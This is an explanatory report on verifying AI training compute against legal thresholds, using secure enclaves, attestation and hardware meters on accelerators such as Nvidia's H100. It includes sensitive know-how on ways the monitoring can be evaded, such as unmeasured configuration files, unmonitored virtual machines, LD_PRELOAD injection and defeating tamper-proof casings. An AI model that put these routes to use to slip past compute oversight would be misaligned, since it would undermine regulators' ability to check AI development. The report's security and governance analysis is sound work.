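# Monitoring AI training runs through secure enclaves on accelerators

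## Training thresholds and the secrecy problem

Several governments now attach legal duties to AI models based on how much computation went into training them, and some proposed international agreements would have states accept similar limits. Both require a way to find out how large a training run was, and secure enclaves are one proposed method. An enclave is a hardware-protected part of a chip that can run code the chip's owner cannot read or alter, and can sign a statement of what it ran. Enclaves on the chips used for training might let an outsider check whether a run passed an agreed limit without revealing the model, its data or its code. Companies already sell some of the parts this would need, but others exist only as designs.

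### The size of a training run

An AI model of the kind these rules target is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start as random values. During training, the developer feeds the model text split into short pieces called tokens, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition, which developers do on accelerators, chips built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Each multiplication or addition of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second.

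A simple formula gives the total for most large language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about four. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for companies that provide such models, and limits it to dense models, which use all their weights on every token.

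In a hypothetical run used as an example throughout, a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute C is then 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The guidelines allow a second way to calculate the figure, which is to multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak rate and the share of that peak they achieved. For the H100, an older Nvidia accelerator, the Commission's worked example assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation. At those values, 10,000 H100s would take about 84 days to complete the invented run.

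### Where the law draws lines

Regulators chose training compute largely because it is available early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, points out that a developer can estimate it before the run begins. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold applies to the companies with the most resources, and larger runs have on the whole produced more capable models. However, the link between compute and capability is loose and weakening. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and some developers now use a good deal of compute after the main run (about a fifth of the total, by one estimate, for the R1 model of the Chinese company DeepSeek). A threshold is therefore a way to choose which models to examine, since even a perfectly verified FLOP count would not establish how dangerous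 a model is.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as consolidated to 27 July 2026. A model presumed to have these capabilities is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must adjust the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 catches too many models from earlier generations.

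California and New York both set their training threshold at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and a bill analysis from the California Legislature describes it as covering only companies that have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. New York wrote its own law, the RAISE Act, then amended it to follow California's definitions, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Both states single out "large" developers, those whose annual gross revenue with affiliates exceeds $500 million. New York's threshold counts integer as well as floating-point operations, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

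President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports from developers who trained models with more than a set amount of compute, and from cloud companies that hosted clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order proved such reporting is administratively workable, but concedes that nobody tested the reports against a developer determined to cheat.

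The strictest figure comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that advocates a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the treaty's "strict threshold" as 10^24 FLOP.

The developer of the hypothetical run would therefore have to notify the European Commission. The run's compute would be just over a third of the California and New York thresholds, but 36 times the limit in MIRI's draft.

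### Figures the developer supplies

In each of these systems, the training compute figure originates with the company being regulated. New York requires the developer to publish a transparency report on its own website before or when it deploys a new model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In Europe, the provider's notification gives its estimate to two significant figures and describes how the provider reached it. The European Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's "best judgement", is accurate to within 30% of the reported value.

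That 30% margin doesn't matter for the invented run, since 30% less than 3.6 × 10^25 is still well over the threshold, but it matters for runs close to the threshold. A developer who estimates 8.0 × 10^24 in good faith has no duty to notify, though the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25. The total must also include computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discarded, but not failed experiments or safety tests. These rules add more leeway because only the developer knows which chip-hours went to which use.

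Besides reading notifications, the Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the provider supplies the documents as well as the notifications. Ansari surveyed the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none of them had an independent technical means of confirming that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

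Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for two estimates of training compute, one based on parameters and tokens and the other on chip time, and comparing them to catch careless errors. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so they would treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A developer who understates both figures together would pass. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect fraud, and that direct verification would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware. Cloud companies' billing records are a partial substitute, but they help less when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About three quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, where the Commission would need another government's help to obtain the records.

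### Four parties and their secrets

Access to the hardware involves more parties than a regulator and a company. Four roles recur in the proposals, and each party has something to protect.

| Party | Role | Wants to hide | Wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | Weights, training data, code, often the exact size of the run | That nobody else can copy them |
| Operator | Runs the data centre | Other customers' work, the site's layout and defences | Enough about use to bill for it and keep the machines running |
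| Verifier | Receives the report | Which runs it suspects, and why | Whether the run crossed the threshold, and whether other runs went unreported |
| Vendor | Designs and certifies the chip | Chip designs, firmware, signing keys | Little about any single run |

One organisation can fill several roles. A large technology company may develop models in its own data centres on chips of its own design, so the verifier faces a developer, operator and vendor that share one interest. Under a treaty, the verifier may be a foreign government or an international agency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses only two roles, a Prover who wants to show compliance and a Verifier who doubts it. The Prover can be a company or a state.

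A verifier could settle the doubt by inspecting the training code, the data and the finished weights and working out the compute directly, but this access would also expose the developer's secrets. At two bytes per weight, the invented model takes up 800 gigabytes, so the product of 84 days on 10,000 accelerators fits on a single disk. Anyone who copied it could run the model without paying for the training, or remove its safeguards. The code contains the methods a company uses to get more from each chip than its competitors do. The data may include personal information and licensed or purchased material. Developers guard even their compute figures. Erben and colleagues found that of the companies with recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published detailed information on its training methods or how it divided its compute.

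A domestic regulator can promise to keep what it learns confidential, and EU law requires the Commission to do so. This does not stop thieves from breaking into the regulator's systems, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Rival states lack even a promise of confidentiality, and they have the strongest reasons both to demand inspection and to refuse it. Baker and colleagues argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot check that others do the same, because restraint on one side alone could leave that side weaker. They also observe that arms-control verification has historically been politically possible only where it avoided leaks that created serious security risks.

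A signed yes-or-no answer would ease this problem. A verifier who received only "above 10^25" or "not above", with proof that an agreed program on genuine hardware computed the answer, would learn less than the Commission does today. Given a figure of 3.6 × 10^25 and a decent guess at the model's size, anyone can estimate the number of training tokens by division. The answer "above 10^25" reveals only that the product of model size and token count exceeds a known value. The answer is useful only if the underlying count is right and no other runs went unreported.

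### Hash, signature and enclave

A hash is a short value of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, computed from a piece of data of any length. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing a single bit produces an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown input. A hash of the 800-gigabyte weight file therefore identifies the file without revealing any of its contents. A hash does not keep its input secret if the input is easy to guess. Given the hash of a whole number between 1 and 100, anyone can hash all hundred numbers and see which one matches.

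A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are two mathematically related numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The private key turns a message into a signature that anyone can check with the public key. A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the message is true. In a chip with an enclave, the signing key traces back to a secret that the vendor fused into the silicon, and the vendor issues certificates stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Gloria Z remarks that without those certificates, a verifier would know only that the message was signed with some key.

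On an ordinary rented server, the operator's management software can read whatever the customer's programs hold in memory. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), uses hardware to block that access, or to encrypt the data before it leaves the processor, under a key that no software can read. The hardware also takes a hash of the software and settings loaded into the enclave, called a measurement, and signs a report of it, called an attestation. A remote party can compare the measurement with the hash of a program it has already examined, and so learn which program is running without seeing the data being processed. The hardware does not stop the program itself from leaking the customer's data, for example by sending it to another server.

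### From cloud privacy to arms control

Chip makers built enclaves for cloud customers who wanted to process sensitive data on machines they did not own, a service known as confidential computing. Early versions such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software. Later ones protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia extended the idea to accelerators with a confidential mode on the H100. AI governance researchers became interested in about 2023, when Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips store snapshots of a model's weights for later checking. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of compute workloads among the field's unsolved problems. In the same year, Baker and colleagues proposed a six-layer scheme for verifying treaties, with security features built into AI chips as one layer. They warned that rule-breakers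 could probably get around the hardware layers until much more research was done.

Gloria Z argues that the commercial origin of confidential computing is an advantage, since companies that sell private AI services already have to solve many of the same problems at their own expense. But confidential computing guards against a dishonest operator looking to cut corners, while monitoring under a treaty may have to guard against a state that owns the data centre, can open the machines, and has influence over the company that made the chips.

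## How an enclave on an accelerator isolates work and reports on it

A training server holds a general-purpose processor (CPU) and several accelerators, often eight. The CPU runs the operating system and the training program and sends the heavy arithmetic to the accelerators, so weights and training data pass through both. An enclave on only the CPU or only the accelerators would leave them exposed on the other. Vendors therefore have had to join two protected areas across a connection that the operator controls, and a verifier has to check both areas before relying on any figure computed inside them.

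### Three kinds of enclave

Intel's SGX protects a single program. The operating system stays outside the enclave, which keeps the amount of trusted software small, but the program has to work within SGX's restrictions.

A confidential virtual machine protects much more. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer with its own operating system, and a program called the hypervisor runs several of them on one server. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP stop the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory. Ordinary training software runs inside without changes, but a flaw anywhere in the virtual machine's operating system is a flaw inside the enclave.

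Other enclaves sit on the accelerator itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for running finished models in enclaves, distinguishes accelerators that have their own protection from those that are only attached to an enclave on the CPU. It warns that the second arrangement is not fully secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Nvidia has built protection into its accelerators since the Hopper-generation H100 and has extended it in the later Blackwell generation. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes a different design, in which Microsoft and Graphcore, a British chip company, added experimental enclave hardware to Graphcore's accelerator, the IPU.

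Nvidia's design works only alongside a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, while Graphcore's can run with an unprotected CPU.

### From power-on to the accelerator's report

Nvidia publishes an outline of how its enclave starts up but leaves many details undocumented. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the rest for the H100 from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between the driver and the chip.

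Nvidia first burns a secret called the Device Identity Key into fuses on the chip at the factory. Every chip has a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. Only one small security processor on the chip can access it.

Five certificates connect that key to Nvidia. The first is Nvidia's root certificate, which is self-signed. The others are, in order, a model certificate, a provisioner certificate, a certificate for the individual chip, and one for the key that signs the chip's reports. Each contains the public key needed to check the signature on the next. The program that checks the chain discards the root certificate supplied by the driver and uses its own copy, since a corrupted driver could otherwise supply a forged chain with a forged root. It also uses an online Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

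When the power comes on, the chip first runs a small program stored in read-only memory. That program loads the next piece of firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip, and checks Nvidia's signature on it before letting it run. Later pieces are checked the same way. This process, called secure boot, blocks firmware that Nvidia has not signed. However, an outsider still can't tell which signed version is running, and older versions may have known flaws.

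Measured boot supplies that information. The chip hashes each component and folds the result into a running record, typically like this:

M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, M is the record, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software that loads later can add to the record but cannot erase what earlier components put there.

The chip then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to produce the attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. The chip signs its reports with this key. Graphcore's design does the same, and Vaswani and colleagues explain that this stops an attack on one version of the firmware from exposing the secrets of another.

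On the CPU, the hypervisor creates the confidential virtual machine. The CPU gives the virtual machine its own temporary encryption key and hashes its initial contents. A circuit in the CPU then encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory. The hypervisor still decides how much memory and processor time the virtual machine gets.

Next, the Nvidia driver inside the virtual machine sets up an encrypted link to the accelerator. The two sides use a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a way to agree on a shared secret over a line that others can read. On an H100, they turn this secret into 44 keys for different kinds of traffic, according to Gu and colleagues. The accelerator can't access the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts each item and leaves it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The accelerator collects the item from there and decrypts it. Both sides also count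 the messages to prevent an operator from recording one and sending it again.

This link is only partly protected. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypted the contents of its management commands to the accelerator but left most of the accompanying bookkeeping unencrypted. An operator could follow the commands' progress and, by editing the bookkeeping, reorder, repeat or drop some of them.

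The accelerator also blocks the usual ways the server's owner reads and changes its settings. To test this, Gu and colleagues read the 16 megabytes of control registers that the H100 exposes to the server. In normal mode, 7.94% of the fields returned a value, compared with only 0.02% (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. They asked Nvidia to explain those 1,042 fields, because nobody outside the company knows what all of them do.

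Finally, a checking program in the virtual machine requests an attestation report from the accelerator. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. Hashing the chip's entire state would be impractical, so Nvidia selects what to measure. It also publishes the expected values for each version of its firmware and driver. The checking program compares the records with these values and rejects the accelerator if any record does not match.

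The accelerator must then be marked as ready for work. According to Nvidia's release notes for Hopper, the driver blocks all workloads until the attestation software or the user sets a "GPU-Ready" bit. This suits a cloud customer, who has good reason to run the check before sending in private data, but a developer who wants to mislead a regulator could set the bit by hand. The verifier must therefore use the CPU's measurement as evidence that the virtual machine ran the attestation software.

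### Where the data is encrypted

Some parts of this system encrypt the data, while others leave it readable but block access to it. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this arrangement for the company's chips.

| Where the data is | Encrypted? | What keeps the operator out |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory of a confidential virtual machine | Yes | A key that no software can read |
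| Bounce buffer and CPU–accelerator link | Yes | Keys agreed between driver and accelerator |
| Memory of an H100 | No | Firewalls on the chip |
| Links between accelerators, Hopper | No | Only the physical security of the server |
| Links between accelerators, Blackwell | Yes | Encryption on the link |
| Memory inside a Graphcore IPU | No | A "trusted mode" that shuts out the server |
| Links between IPUs | No in the prototype | Only the physical security of the server |

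Access control is enough against a hypervisor or an administrator with a remote login, but it protects much less against someone who opens the server and attaches probes to an unencrypted link. Nvidia says it defends against simple physical attacks, such as a listening device on the connection to the CPU, but not against sophisticated ones.

With a compatible CPU, Blackwell can also skip the bounce buffer. The two chips encrypt traffic directly on the connection between them, which is faster because they don't have to copy the data into a shared area first.

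### The verifier's challenge and the release of keys

A remote verifier sees only a signed report, and the operator could resend an old report whose signature is still valid. To rule this out, the verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the CPU includes it in what it signs. The operator could not have known the number in advance, so the CPU must have signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce.

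Meta left this step out of an early version of WhatsApp's Private Processing, a service that runs AI models on users' encrypted messages inside enclaves. The security company Trail of Bits audited the service before launch and reported in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that the attestations contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the user's phone. Anyone who broke into one enclave once could have kept its attestation and its connection keys and used them to run a fake server indefinitely. Meta now includes a random value from each connection in the attestation.

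For a server with accelerators, the verifier needs evidence about both the CPU and the accelerators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the remote party checks an Intel report on the virtual machine together with an Nvidia report on the accelerator. With eight accelerators per virtual machine, the hypothetical run on 10,000 H100s would produce 1,250 CPU reports and 10,000 accelerator reports, which the verifier would have to match up.

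No one should send secrets to the enclave until these checks are complete. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights are stored encrypted, and a separate key server holds the key. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in its attestation. If the attestation is valid, the server encrypts the storage key with that public key and sends it back. The message crosses the operator's network, but only the enclave can decrypt it. The protection depends on who can edit the key server's rules. An attacker who takes over the developer's cloud account could add themselves to the list of permitted users and decrypt the weights without any enclave.

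Key release protects the developer's secrets from the operator, but it gives a verifier little control over the developer, because the developer owns the data and can train on an unprotected machine instead.

### A report that covers the job

Graphcore's design puts the root of trust in a separate security chip on the accelerator board. At first power-on, this chip generates its own secret at random, so even the manufacturer never learns it. Nvidia's chips receive their identity key during manufacture.

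In Vaswani and colleagues' version, the developer compiles the training program on a trusted machine elsewhere, encrypts it and uploads it. The security chip switches the accelerator into trusted mode, wipes its memory and hashes its configuration. It then signs a report containing this hash and a hash of the job's manifest, a file the compiler produces along with the program. The developer and the owners of the training data check the report and send their keys. The accelerator decrypts the program and data as they arrive, and the server's CPU only passes encrypted blocks along.

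That manifest is an advantage for monitoring. An Nvidia accelerator's report covers firmware and settings, so a verifier has to rely on the CPU's measurement of the virtual machine to learn what job the accelerator is doing. On an IPU, the compiler decides in advance how the program will use every core, memory area and connection, and the server's software cannot redirect the program later. Several parties can compile the same training script and confirm that they get the same manifest and program. A verifier who did this would know a great deal about the job before it started, but would need to see the script, which is one of the things the developer wants to hide.

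The hardware was a prototype, and Vaswani and colleagues wrote that much work remained before production. The links between IPUs and the connection between the security chip and the accelerator were both open to physical tampering. The researchers proposed to fix both in a later generation by moving the security circuit onto the accelerator and encrypting the links between IPUs.

### What a valid attestation proves

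A valid attestation proves that a chip with a vendor-certified key loaded software with a particular hash, in a particular configuration. If it includes the verifier's nonce, it also proves that the chip signed it after the verifier sent the nonce. It proves that the chip is genuine only if the vendor has kept its signing keys safe.

A program with a serious bug has just as valid a hash as a correct one, so someone has to read the source code and then establish that it produces that hash. This can be hard even for a willing company. In the full audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) noted that outsiders could not rebuild WhatsApp's virtual machines from public sources and get identical files.

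Training runs pose an added difficulty because their code is secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic avoid this problem by making the measured program a generic loader that all parties can inspect. The secret model enters later as encrypted data. A training monitor could copy this arrangement and do its counting in the inspected part. The developer's secret code would then have to be unable to bypass or alter the count, and only a review of the inspected part, not the attestation, can establish that.

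Attestation describes the software only as it was at launch. Gloria Z points out that if someone compromises the operating system after start-up, they can replace programs or edit settings while the launch measurement stays the same. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, narrows this gap with a small start-up program that the measurement covers. The program enforces a fixed configuration file, collects the accelerators' attestations and adds the outcome to the signed report. The report then also covers the first moments of operation, but it would still not show that someone had exploited a flaw three weeks into a run.

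An attestation also does not rule out other work. Confidential virtual machines cannot access one another, so a truthful report from one contains no information about the others. Gloria Z gives the example of an operator who starts a second virtual machine without the monitoring. Nvidia's release notes list support for several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own accelerator. The owner can also take an accelerator out of confidential mode by changing a stored setting and resetting the chip. The reset destroys the keys shared with the virtual machine, so a monitoring program in the virtual machine would lose contact with the accelerator. The program could record the gap, but not what the accelerator did during it.

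### Settings left out of the hash

Even within one virtual machine, the measurement covers only what its engineers chose to include. If they leave out a setting that affects how the program behaves, an attacker can change the behaviour without changing the hash. Gloria Z thinks such omissions may be the most likely way for attestation to fail.

The WhatsApp audit shows how easily this happens. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the system in February 2025 and reported 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. One issue concerned environment variables, which are settings a program receives from the operating system when it starts. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load extra code. WhatsApp's virtual machines read their environment variables from a file after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used that file to load code that copied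 every message to another server, and users' phones would still have accepted the attestation. Meta now restricts which characters the variables can contain and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

The consultants found that the measurement also omitted the ACPI tables, the list of hardware that a hypervisor gives a virtual machine at start-up. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device with the right to read and write any part of memory, and the virtual machine would have granted it access. Meta wrote its own bootloader to verify the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

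Other findings involved available evidence that nobody checked properly. WhatsApp's app read the security patch level of the AMD firmware from the firmware's own report, so old firmware under an attacker's control could have reported a current patch level. The app now checks the level against a certificate signed by AMD. The last of the 28 findings was that the part of the service running language models on Nvidia accelerators did not verify the accelerators' attestation. Even if the CPU's report was perfect, users had no evidence about the chip that did most of the computation. Hess and colleagues recommended another review once Meta had finished that part of the service.

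Trail of Bits regards these as implementation mistakes rather than flaws in the idea of an enclave, and expects other companies to repeat them. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and left eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity. That is a good outcome, but Meta had hired the auditors and wanted the issues fixed, whereas in a monitoring scheme the company that sets up the virtual machine may benefit from an incorrect report.

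If a monitoring program reads its threshold from a configuration file that the measurement omits, a developer can change the threshold without changing the program's approved hash. In the hypothetical run, which uses 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer could raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, and the verifier would receive a properly signed report of "not above".

### Confidential mode turns off the counters

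Most processors contain performance counters, circuits that count events such as completed instructions or memory accesses. Programmers use them to find out what slows their code down. The counters would also be an obvious way to measure training compute, since the chip does the counting without involving the developer's software.

Nvidia disables performance counters in confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that it does so on both Hopper and Blackwell because someone who could read the counters might infer what a workload was doing. Nvidia's developer site also describes the H100 as having every performance counter off in this mode. The chips also let the server's management controller, which technicians use for remote maintenance, access only anonymous information about the card's health.

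Another mode, DevTools, leaves the counters on so that programmers can tune their software. According to Nvidia's white paper, DevTools keeps all the encryption running, but the slides of an Nvidia talk, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, list the protections as off. An accelerator in DevTools mode fails attestation, according to the Hopper release notes, so this discrepancy hardly matters to a verifier. Nobody can switch modes while the chip is running, so a monitor could not turn the counters on for a quick reading in the middle of a run.

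The danger that Nvidia guards against is real. Gloria Z cites CounterSEVeillance, a set of attacks that used performance counters to extract secrets from AMD's enclaves. According to Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues in *TEEcorrelate*, AMD lets the host read the counters, which leaves the enclave open to leaks, while Intel restricts access to them, making abnormal behaviour in an enclave harder to detect. *TEEcorrelate* proposes a defence meant to keep the useful information while blocking the attacks.

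Training thresholds may be an easier case than the ones that worry security engineers, because a verifier needs only one total for a run that lasts weeks. An attacker learns most from frequent readings that he can tie to small stretches of a program. A vendor could let firmware inside the enclave read the counters and sign only the total, so that neither the operator nor the verifier saw the individual readings. None of Nvidia's three documented modes (off, on and DevTools) works this way. With the counters off, a monitor on today's Nvidia accelerators has to derive its count from the training software or from the time the chips spent working.

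## Counting the computation of a training run

Chip time is easy to record, and multiplying it by the accelerator's peak rate gives an upper limit on the computation performed. Training programs rarely come near that rate, so the limit can be several times the true figure. A more accurate count requires a meter that tracks the operations the chip performs. Researchers have proposed three hardware designs for such a meter, and a developer could also build one into the training software.

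### The limit that chip time gives

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run uses 16,384 accelerators. Each has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of an H100, and the training program achieves 40% of it. Together the chips perform:

16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.55 × 10^18 FLOP/s

At that rate, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP take about 5.5 million seconds, or 64 days, and use 25 million chip-hours. A verifier who knows only the chip-hours and the peak has to allow for every chip running at full speed throughout:

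25 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

This limit is 2.5 times the true figure. It would be just low enough to show that the run stayed below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold, would give a limit of 1.25 × 10^26, so the verifier could not confirm that the run stayed below the threshold. With the EU's threshold of 10^25, the verifier could not confirm this for any run between 4 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

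The gap between the limit and the true figure widens when the chips work less efficiently. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives 35–50% of peak as the healthy range for training. The paper, by engineers at Nvidia, reports an average of about 20% over two weeks on a group of the company's clusters. At 20%, the limit is five times the true figure.

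Monitoring tools also report GPU utilisation, which is the share of time in which the chip was running any program, however little arithmetic the program did (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, 2026). It therefore doesn't help to count a training run's computation.

The verifier also needs to know which peak rate applies, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,978 trillion for 8-bit numbers. If the verifier cannot rule out 8-bit arithmetic, the upper limit on the hypothetical run's computation doubles to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the verifier can no longer conclude that the run stayed below California's threshold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can also use 4-bit numbers, at four times their 16-bit rate.

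### What a meter can record

Besides time and arithmetic, a meter could record several other things, which Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare.

| What the meter records | What a verifier can learn from it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The most arithmetic the chips can have done | Far above the true figure |
| Arithmetic operations | The quantity the thresholds refer to | The counter or formula must be right |
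| Instructions sent to the chip | The type and size of each calculation | The chip must execute what it receives |
| Memory contents | The model's architecture and its state at a given moment | The meter handles the developer's secrets |
| Traffic between chips | Which chips worked together | Says little about the amount of arithmetic |
| Power use | A rough check on the other records | Cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing |

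Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several of these records, since a cheater would have to falsify them all consistently. For a large run, traffic between chips matters most, because a single accelerator always appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication and only its exchanges with other chips show which job it belongs to.

### Small blocks that demand a licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each accelerator. Each block controls a minor but essential part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data one way or the other, and holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. To obtain an allowance, the block generates a random nonce and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator, which signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature with a hardwired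 public key and raises its allowance by a set amount. Each operation the block performs lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

The authoriser receives only random numbers, so it learns nothing about the model. It knows how many licences it has issued, and therefore the most work the chips can have done, but it doesn't receive a measurement of the actual work. This upper limit could be tighter than one based on chip time, because an idle chip does not use up its allowance. But Petrie leaves open which part of the chip each block should control, and someone would have to work out how many FLOP correspond to a unit such as one switched packet of data. The blocks also do not record which training run the work belonged to.

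The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block and takes about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie estimates that a whole block takes about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. In a rough calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. At that rate, the hypothetical run would need about 2.1 billion licences, or 380 a second for 64 days.

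The main defence is the large number of blocks, since an attacker would have to disable most of them on every chip without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie notes that a developer might get around the blocks by writing a program that uses only parts of the chip they don't control, so auditors would have to check the layout for such gaps. Petrie also notes that anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences. Ansari adds that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no sealed boundary around them.

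### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes putting the monitoring in one place. The design, called FlexHEG, seals the accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof physical casing rather than an enclave. A small second computer inside the casing, the guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and the outside world. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

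In the most secure version, all data and instructions pass through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor can read. The interlock encrypts whatever leaves the casing. Because the guarantee processor also controls the exchange of keys, it can determine which other accelerators can read the data. The guarantee processor then produces a signed certificate, which could state only that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train.

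The interlock handles the traffic, but the arithmetic takes place inside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest counting the operations with the accelerator's own performance counters, analysing the code sent to it, or estimating the count from its power use. The guarantee processor could also repeat a random sample of the calculations to check the accelerator's report. To keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, the guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

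Encryption adds overhead too. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the H100's fast links to other accelerators would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and that encrypting the much slower connection to the CPU would take 0.5%. These are rough estimates for encryption alone. Ansari notes that nobody has published the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor.

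A manufacturer could build the interlock into the accelerator, into a small chip beside it or into its memory. The interlock could also go in the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data centres can already replace these cards, so this may be the quickest way to equip existing hardware. But accelerators in the same server exchange data over their own links without using the card, so the casing would probably have to enclose the whole server.

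A casing used to count past computation only needs to show an inspector that someone has opened it. A casing used to enforce a limit on future runs must detect an intrusion itself and disable the chip before the attacker can remove the monitor. Either kind must let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they cannot say at what cost per chip.

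New rules would arrive as software updates, which the guarantee processor would accept only if enough parties from a fixed group had signed them. Ansari considers one sealed processor easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but points out that an attacker who breaks that processor defeats the whole monitor.

### Counters already on the chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a third hardware design, which uses counters that accelerators already have. The chip records clock cycles or another sign of activity, preferably inside an enclave, and signs the readings with its own key.

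There are two ways to get from counter readings to FLOP. Detailed profiling tools count each type of instruction. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of the speed and energy use of AI programs on small Nvidia devices, adds the results up like this:

FLOP = 2 × fused multiply-adds + multiplications + additions

A fused multiply-add performs a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, so it counts as two operations. Each instruction for the chip's matrix circuits performs far more operations, and *Pagoda* multiplies the count of these instructions by 2,048 for one generation of Nvidia chips. Instruction-level profiling slows the program, so developers use it for short tests.

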